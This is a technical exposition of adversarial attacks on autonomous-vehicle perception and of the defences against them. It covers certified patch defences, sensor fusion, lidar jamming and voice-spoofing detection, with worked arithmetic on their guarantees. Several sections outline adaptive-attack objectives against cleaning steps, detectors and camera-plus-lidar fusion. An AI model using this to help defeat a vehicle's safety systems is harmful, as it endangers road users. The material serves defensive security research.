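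Even a measure of behaviour needs an exact definition. *RACF* counts a stop as successful only if the vehicle brakes within a set distance, so a vehicle that brakes late but still stops counts as a failure. This rule is reasonable for a safety test, but a reader who sees only the attack's success rate might assume that every failure was a vehicle running the stop sign.

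## Defences and what they guarantee

Every defence depends on an assumption about the attacker, and an attacker who knows the defence will try to violate that assumption. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. A defence tested only against older attacks may therefore look much stronger than it is.

| Defence | Assumption | How an adaptive attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the input | The attacker ignored the cleaning step | Optimises through the cleaning step |
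| Training on attacked examples | The attack resembles those used in training | Changes the input in another way |
| Certificate against patches | There is one patch of limited size | Uses a larger patch, several patches or light |
| Comparing sensors | The attacker can fool only one sensor | Builds an object that fools both |
| Checks at the sensor | False signals differ from real ones in frequency or timing | Imitates real signals or reacts quickly |
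| Detecting or removing the attack | The attack leaves a recognisable trace | Optimises against the detector too |

### Cleaning the input

Blurring or compressing an adversarial picture can restore the correct label if the attacker didn't expect it. An attacker who expects this cleaning step $g$ can compute the gradient through both $g$ and the classifier. For blur, this takes very little extra work because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones.

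The defender can choose a different blur at random for each picture, but the attacker can then average over the possible blurs:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G}\big[J(g(x'), y)\big].$$

An attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT) to optimise a perturbation over the blurs used to clean an image, instead of over viewpoints. Cleaning is especially weak against physical attacks, because a sticker that works from many distances already has to survive a camera's blur and noise.

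Some defences against patches smooth areas where the colour changes abruptly. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that adaptive attacks defeated both this method and another based on watermarking. According to Levine and Feizi's *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), the best practical defence on ImageNet at the time classified 71% of clean pictures correctly. Chiang and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 14% with patches that covered about 2% of the picture.

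### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the correct label anyway:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which the defender usually solves approximately with projected gradient descent. With 20 steps, each training picture needs 20 extra gradient computations, and training takes roughly 21 times as long. Training against physical attacks takes even more computation. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 rendered pictures per step, so 20 such steps would require 800 pictures per training example. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean pictures.

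The model learns to resist only the changes it was trained on, the set $S$. Mądry's digit classifier withstood small changes to every pixel but failed on every picture when Gilmer's team altered the background without a limit. A defender worried about stickers can train on patches instead, as Rao, Stutz and Schiele did in 2020. But this doesn't prove the model is safe, because an attacker with a better search method may find a patch the training missed.

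### A guarantee from counting votes

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the result for a particular picture. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

Levine and Feizi's certificate uses vertical bands of the picture, each $s$ columns wide. One band starts at every column, and bands that run past the right edge continue from the left. For each band, the rest of the picture is blanked out and the classifier assigns a label. The most common label becomes the prediction. A picture with 32 columns therefore produces 32 votes.

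Suppose that a patch covers $m$ columns, from column $p$ to column $p + m - 1$. A band that starts at column $b$ touches the patch only if

$$p - s + 1 \le b \le p + m - 1.$$

There are $m + s - 1$ such starting positions, so the patch can affect at most that many votes. In the worst case, each affected vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The result is therefore safe if

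$$n_{\text{first}} - n_{\text{second}} > 2(m + s - 1).$$

With $m = 5$ and $s = 4$, the patch affects at most eight votes, so the lead must exceed 16 to guarantee the label. If the count is 25 to 7, the attacker can at best make it 17 to 15, so the label stays the same. If the count is 24 to 8, the attacker can force a tie, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photos, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of pictures against 5-by-5-pixel patches. On ImageNet, they certified only 13.9% against 42-by-42-pixel patches, and accuracy on clean pictures was 44.6%. Chiang and colleagues had reduced the practical defence to a similar figure, 14%. A better attack could reduce that 14% further, but no patch of the stated size can reduce the certified figure.

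### Hiding the patch with masks

PatchCleanser, published in 2022, masks one part of the picture at a time and leaves the rest visible, whereas a classifier limited to a narrow band misses most of the picture. The masks overlap so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is.

If the classifier gives the same label under every mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that led to a minority label and tries a second mask in every position. If the minority label stays the same under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

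The picture has a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. This is enough because one of the masks, $M$, hides the patch. With $M$ applied, the patched and clean pictures are identical, so the classifier gives the correct label whatever the second mask covers. A wrong minority label fails the test because adding $M$ as the second mask restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes when $M$ is the first mask. If it is the majority label, PatchCleanser returns it because no wrong label passes.

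Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that PatchCleanser worked badly on German traffic signs. With a normally trained network, 36 masks and patches covering 2.4% of the picture, it certified only 4.8% of pictures. Masks near the centre hid the digits or symbol that distinguish one sign from another. A smaller network reached only 1.7%, and none of the 651 speed-limit pictures was certified with it. The team then trained the larger network on pictures covered by pairs of the same masks, which raised its certified accuracy to 60.0%. They don't say how many speed-limit pictures were certified after this training.

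In tests with actual patches, added digitally, the retrained network with PatchCleanser labelled 85.7% of patched pictures correctly, compared with 76.6% for a normal network without a defence. The patches were designed to fool the network without PatchCleanser, so the 85.7% doesn't measure how well the defence would resist an adaptive attack. The certified 60.0% covers adaptive attacks within the patch limit. The 36 masks form 666 combinations, counting single masks, so checking all of them for 30 pictures a second would mean running the classifier about 20,000 times a second.

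The highest certified accuracy reported on ImageNet is 75.5% for patches covering 2% of the picture, from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). PatchCleanser reaches 62.1%, and a version with improved training reaches 64.9%. CertMask needs only one round of masks, arranged so that a fixed number of them, $k$, hide each possible patch. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, CertMask returns that label.

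The published theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but they don't prove that this voting rule is safe. Suppose that $k = 6$ and a patch makes the classifier give the same wrong label under exactly six of the masks that leave it visible. If the labels under all the other masks are correct, the rule returns the wrong label. Such a patch may be hard to find, but a certificate has to rule it out. The 64.9% is therefore the safer figure to rely on.

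PatchCleanser's certificates also apply only to clean pictures, but a picture taken by a car may already contain an adversarial patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can certify such pictures. It uses up to four masks at once and assumes that each picture contains at most one patch. On ImageNet, it certified 35.1% of adversarially patched pictures with patches 16 pixels wide, while the earlier masking method certified none.

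### From pixels to centimetres

These guarantees limit the patch's size in pixels, but the attacker chooses its size in centimetres. For a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 20 centimetres wide covers

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 0.2}{20} = 10 \text{ pixels at 20 metres} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1{,}000 \times 0.2}{5} = 40 \text{ pixels at 5 metres}.$$

With bands four columns wide, the required lead rises from more than 26 votes to more than 86 as the car approaches. A certificate for the distant patch does not cover the close one. Certified accuracy also falls as patches grow. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports an almost linear decline, to between 29.9% and 57.3% for patches of size 96. Its guarantee can also be weaker, ensuring only that the correct label stays among the model's top few.

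Cropping the picture to the sign and scaling it to a standard size solves the distance problem, because the patch then always covers the same share of the picture. If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills the crop, a patch covering 2.4% of the crop is about 12 centimetres wide. A 20-centimetre patch covers about 7%, so Saxena and colleagues' certificate would not apply. Software must also find the sign first, and a certificate for the classifier doesn't cover that step.

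A guarantee limited to one patch does not cover some of the best-known physical attacks. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, put stickers in several places on a stop sign. A lamp that changes the camera's exposure, or a sticker on the lens, can affect most of the image, which is more than a small mask can cover.

### Comparing sensors

A car with a camera and a lidar can compare their results, but the rule for combining them makes either hiding an object or faking one easier than the other. Suppose an attacker attempting either attack can fool the camera with probability $a$ and the lidar with probability $b$, independently.

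| The car brakes if | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor detects an obstacle | $ab$ | $a + b - ab$ |
| Both sensors detect an obstacle | $a + b - ab$ | $ab$ |

With $a = b = 0.3$, one kind of attack succeeds 9% of the time and the other 51%, and switching to the other rule only exchanges these rates.

The formulas also assume that fooling one sensor doesn't help to fool the other. An object's shape affects both the picture and the lidar points, so an attacker can optimise one shape against both models:

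$$\min_{\text{shape}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{camera}} + L_{\text{lidar}}\big].$$

Here each loss is low when the model misses the object, and the average is over positions and lighting. Cao and colleagues studied such objects in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). A second lidar of the same type would help even less, since both would measure the same shape.

Many cars use a neural network instead of a fixed rule to combine data from their sensors. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested one such network and eight detectors that use only lidar. They simulated attacks on 195 recorded drives, either adding up to 1,000 points in the shape of a car or removing 90% to 100% of the points in a sector around a real car. The table shows results for four of the detectors under the densest injection at a fixed place on the road and under the widest removal.

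| Detector | Input | False car reported | Real car hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | One lidar scan | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | One lidar scan and camera pictures | 37% | 68% |
| MSF-8f | Eight lidar scans | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 lidar scans | 50% | 50% |

LoGoNet did little better than CenterPoint, although the attacks left its camera images untouched. When the simulation removed every point in a narrower sector, LoGoNet missed the car every time. However, Zhang and colleagues counted a car as hidden unless the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 70%. A network that recognised the car in the image but misjudged its distance would therefore count as having missed it, even though the vehicle using that network might still brake.

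Detectors that did better on clean data tended to resist removal attacks better but injection attacks worse. The team suspects the cause is a common training method that copies the lidar points of cars from one scan into another. The copies give the detector more examples but also teach it to accept cars pasted into a scene. The team's evidence for this is indirect.

Earlier scans gave only limited protection. For a detector that combines four scans, removing points from the newest scan alone raised the attack's success rate from zero to about 47%. With all four scans affected, the rate reached about 90%. It fell to about 15% once the newest scan was clean again, with the other three still affected. The detector evidently relies most on the newest scan, unlike the sign memory in some commercial cars, which incidentally defends against hiding attacks.

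### Checks at the sensor

Since a sensor can't authenticate the light or sound it receives, defences at the sensor rely on physical differences between real and false signals. The simplest are filtering and shielding. A filter can remove ultrasound before it reaches a microphone's amplifier, but not a false signal at the same frequency as speech. Shielding weakens a signal but doesn't limit the attacker's power. Barua and Al Faruque note that a strong enough magnetic field can penetrate even a thick shield.

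A designer can also cancel the false signal through the timing of the measurements. Suppose that sound shakes an accelerometer and adds $A \sin(2\pi f t)$ to the true acceleration $u$. If the sensor measures twice, half a period apart, the average is

$$\frac{\big(u + A\sin\phi\big) + \big(u + A\sin(\phi + \pi)\big)}{2} = u.$$

For sound at 5,000 hertz, half a period is a tenth of a millisecond, and the true acceleration barely changes in that time. If a sensor always measures at the same point of the sound wave, the wave adds the same error every time, which looks like steady acceleration. Random timing turns that error into noise, which is easier to recognise. According to Barua and Al Faruque, neither method stops a false signal at frequencies the sensor is meant to measure. Many defences also fail if the attack drives the electronics to their maximum output, because the true value is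 then lost.

Sensors that send out their own signal can use challenge and response. PyCRA, the early version that researchers bypassed with a low-cost circuit, switches the transmitter off at random moments. If the receiver still detects a signal during the silence, someone else must be sending it. If each of ten periods has an even chance of being silent, an attacker who has to guess in advance has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. But the sensor makes no measurements while it is silent, so more challenges mean fewer measurements.

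If the attacker's circuit can detect the silence and stop transmitting before the sensor takes its next reading, the attacker doesn't have to guess. A faster sensor would leave the attacker less time, but the attacker could also build a faster circuit.

### Detecting replayed speech

An attacker can play an altered recording to a voice authentication system to pass as someone else. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) collected about 630,000 such attacks for *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, most of them played through one of three loudspeakers and recorded with one of three phones. They made these recordings in a soundproof studio with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker.

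Their detector learned only from genuine speech, because nobody can collect examples of every possible attack. A neural network $h$ turns each recording into a point in a space of many dimensions, and training gathers genuine speech around a centre $c$. The detector rejects a recording $x$ if it is too far away:

$$\lVert h(x) - c \rVert > R.$$

The equal error rate was 11.2%, meaning that at one setting of $R$ the detector missed about 11% of attacks and wrongly rejected about 11% of genuine recordings. The rate of wrong rejections was 2.6% for audiobook recordings but 19.9% for YouTube clips, which contain more background noise. A telephone bank with 10,000 genuine calls a day would wrongly reject 260 of them at the lower rate and 1,990 at the higher one.

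The genuine recordings had not gone through the team's loudspeakers and phones, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise playback instead of adversarial changes. This could still be useful, since a bank has little reason to accept any recording. But the result doesn't show whether the detector could detect adversarial noise played while a genuine customer speaks.

Wang and colleagues designed the attacks to fool the voice authentication systems, not the detector. An adaptive attacker could add a penalty for being outside the radius:

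$$\max_{\delta} \; \text{match}(x + \delta) - \lambda \max\big(0, \lVert h(x + \delta) - c \rVert - R\big).$$

The first term is high when the system mistakes the speaker for the target, and the second keeps the recording close to genuine speech. The detector's published error rate does not measure how well it would resist this attack.

### Rebuilding jammed lidar data

When an attacker fires rapid laser pulses to scatter a pedestrian's lidar points, the real echoes still reach the sensor. A lidar normally keeps only the strongest peak in each direction, and during an attack that peak usually comes from the attacker's laser. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, used the full recording of the returning light instead.

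Many lidars fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses appear in all the recordings made at that moment. Real echoes arrive at different times because the lasers hit objects at different distances. Suppose that two lasers record these pulses:

- Laser A receives pulses after 100, 133 and 200 nanoseconds.
- Laser B receives pulses after 100, 160 and 200 nanoseconds.

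The pulses at 100 and 200 nanoseconds probably come from the attacker. The other two indicate objects about 20 and 24 metres away.

In simulations, subtracting the average of the recordings recovered less than half of the points. It left traces of the attack and weakened real echoes. A neural network trained to label each pulse as real or false recovered at least 82%.

The team then attacked a prototype lidar that fires 96 lasers at once. The network had learned only from simulated attacks. When the lidar stood still, a detector found 92% of the hidden vehicles after reconstruction. On drives at up to 30.5 km/h, it found 73%. The vehicles were between about 3 and 59 metres away. The team couldn't repeat the drives without the attack, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 27% the detector would have missed anyway.

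Yoshida and colleagues trained the network on pulses that were faster and less regular than those of known attacks. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the network and tried to fool it. The method depends on an attacker being unable to send different pulses to different receivers inside the lidar. They argue that aiming several beams less than a millimetre wide at a moving car is impractical, which is reasonable for roadside attackers but wouldn't apply to malware inside the lidar.

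The network may also create objects that aren't there, and the team did not analyse this separately for the drives. They recommend switching the network on only when another program detects an attack, and cite one that detects at least 90% of attacks at cruising speed. If that detector caught exactly 90% and its misses were independent of the network's, the two together would recover about 66% of hidden vehicles in the driving test.

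### What false alarms cost

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. A check that wrongly flags one picture in 1,000 would raise 108 false alarms an hour. Requiring three flagged pictures in a row would reduce the rate to about one false alarm every 9,000 hours if the errors were independent. But consecutive pictures are almost identical, so errors tend to come in runs, and the true rate would be higher.

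If the car responds to an alarm by braking hard, it endangers whoever is behind it. At 60 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 25 metres before starting to brake. If both cars brake equally hard, a driver following less than 25 metres behind will hit the car in front.

A defence can also make more errors when nobody is attacking. In Saxena and colleagues' test, the normal network without a defence got 0.8% of clean pictures wrong, while the retrained network with PatchCleanser got 6.3% wrong. Suppose that a share $q$ of signs carries patches like those in the test and that all errors are equally bad. The defence reduces the total number of errors only if

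$$9.1\,q > 5.5\,(1 - q),$$

which means that more than 38% of signs must carry a patch. Against an attacker who always fools the undefended network, and with the defended one correct only in the certified 60% of cases, the threshold falls to about 8%. Both figures are far above any plausible share of attacked signs. The defence makes sense only if an error caused by an attacker is much more harmful than an ordinary one, or if the car switches it on only when it has a reason for suspicion.

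Slowing down gently is less dangerous than emergency braking and gives the sensors more time to collect clean data. But attackers can try to trigger any automatic response. In one attack, a projected pattern triggered emergency braking, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective against it. If a car stops whenever it detects an attack, someone can block a road by staging an attack that is easy to detect.
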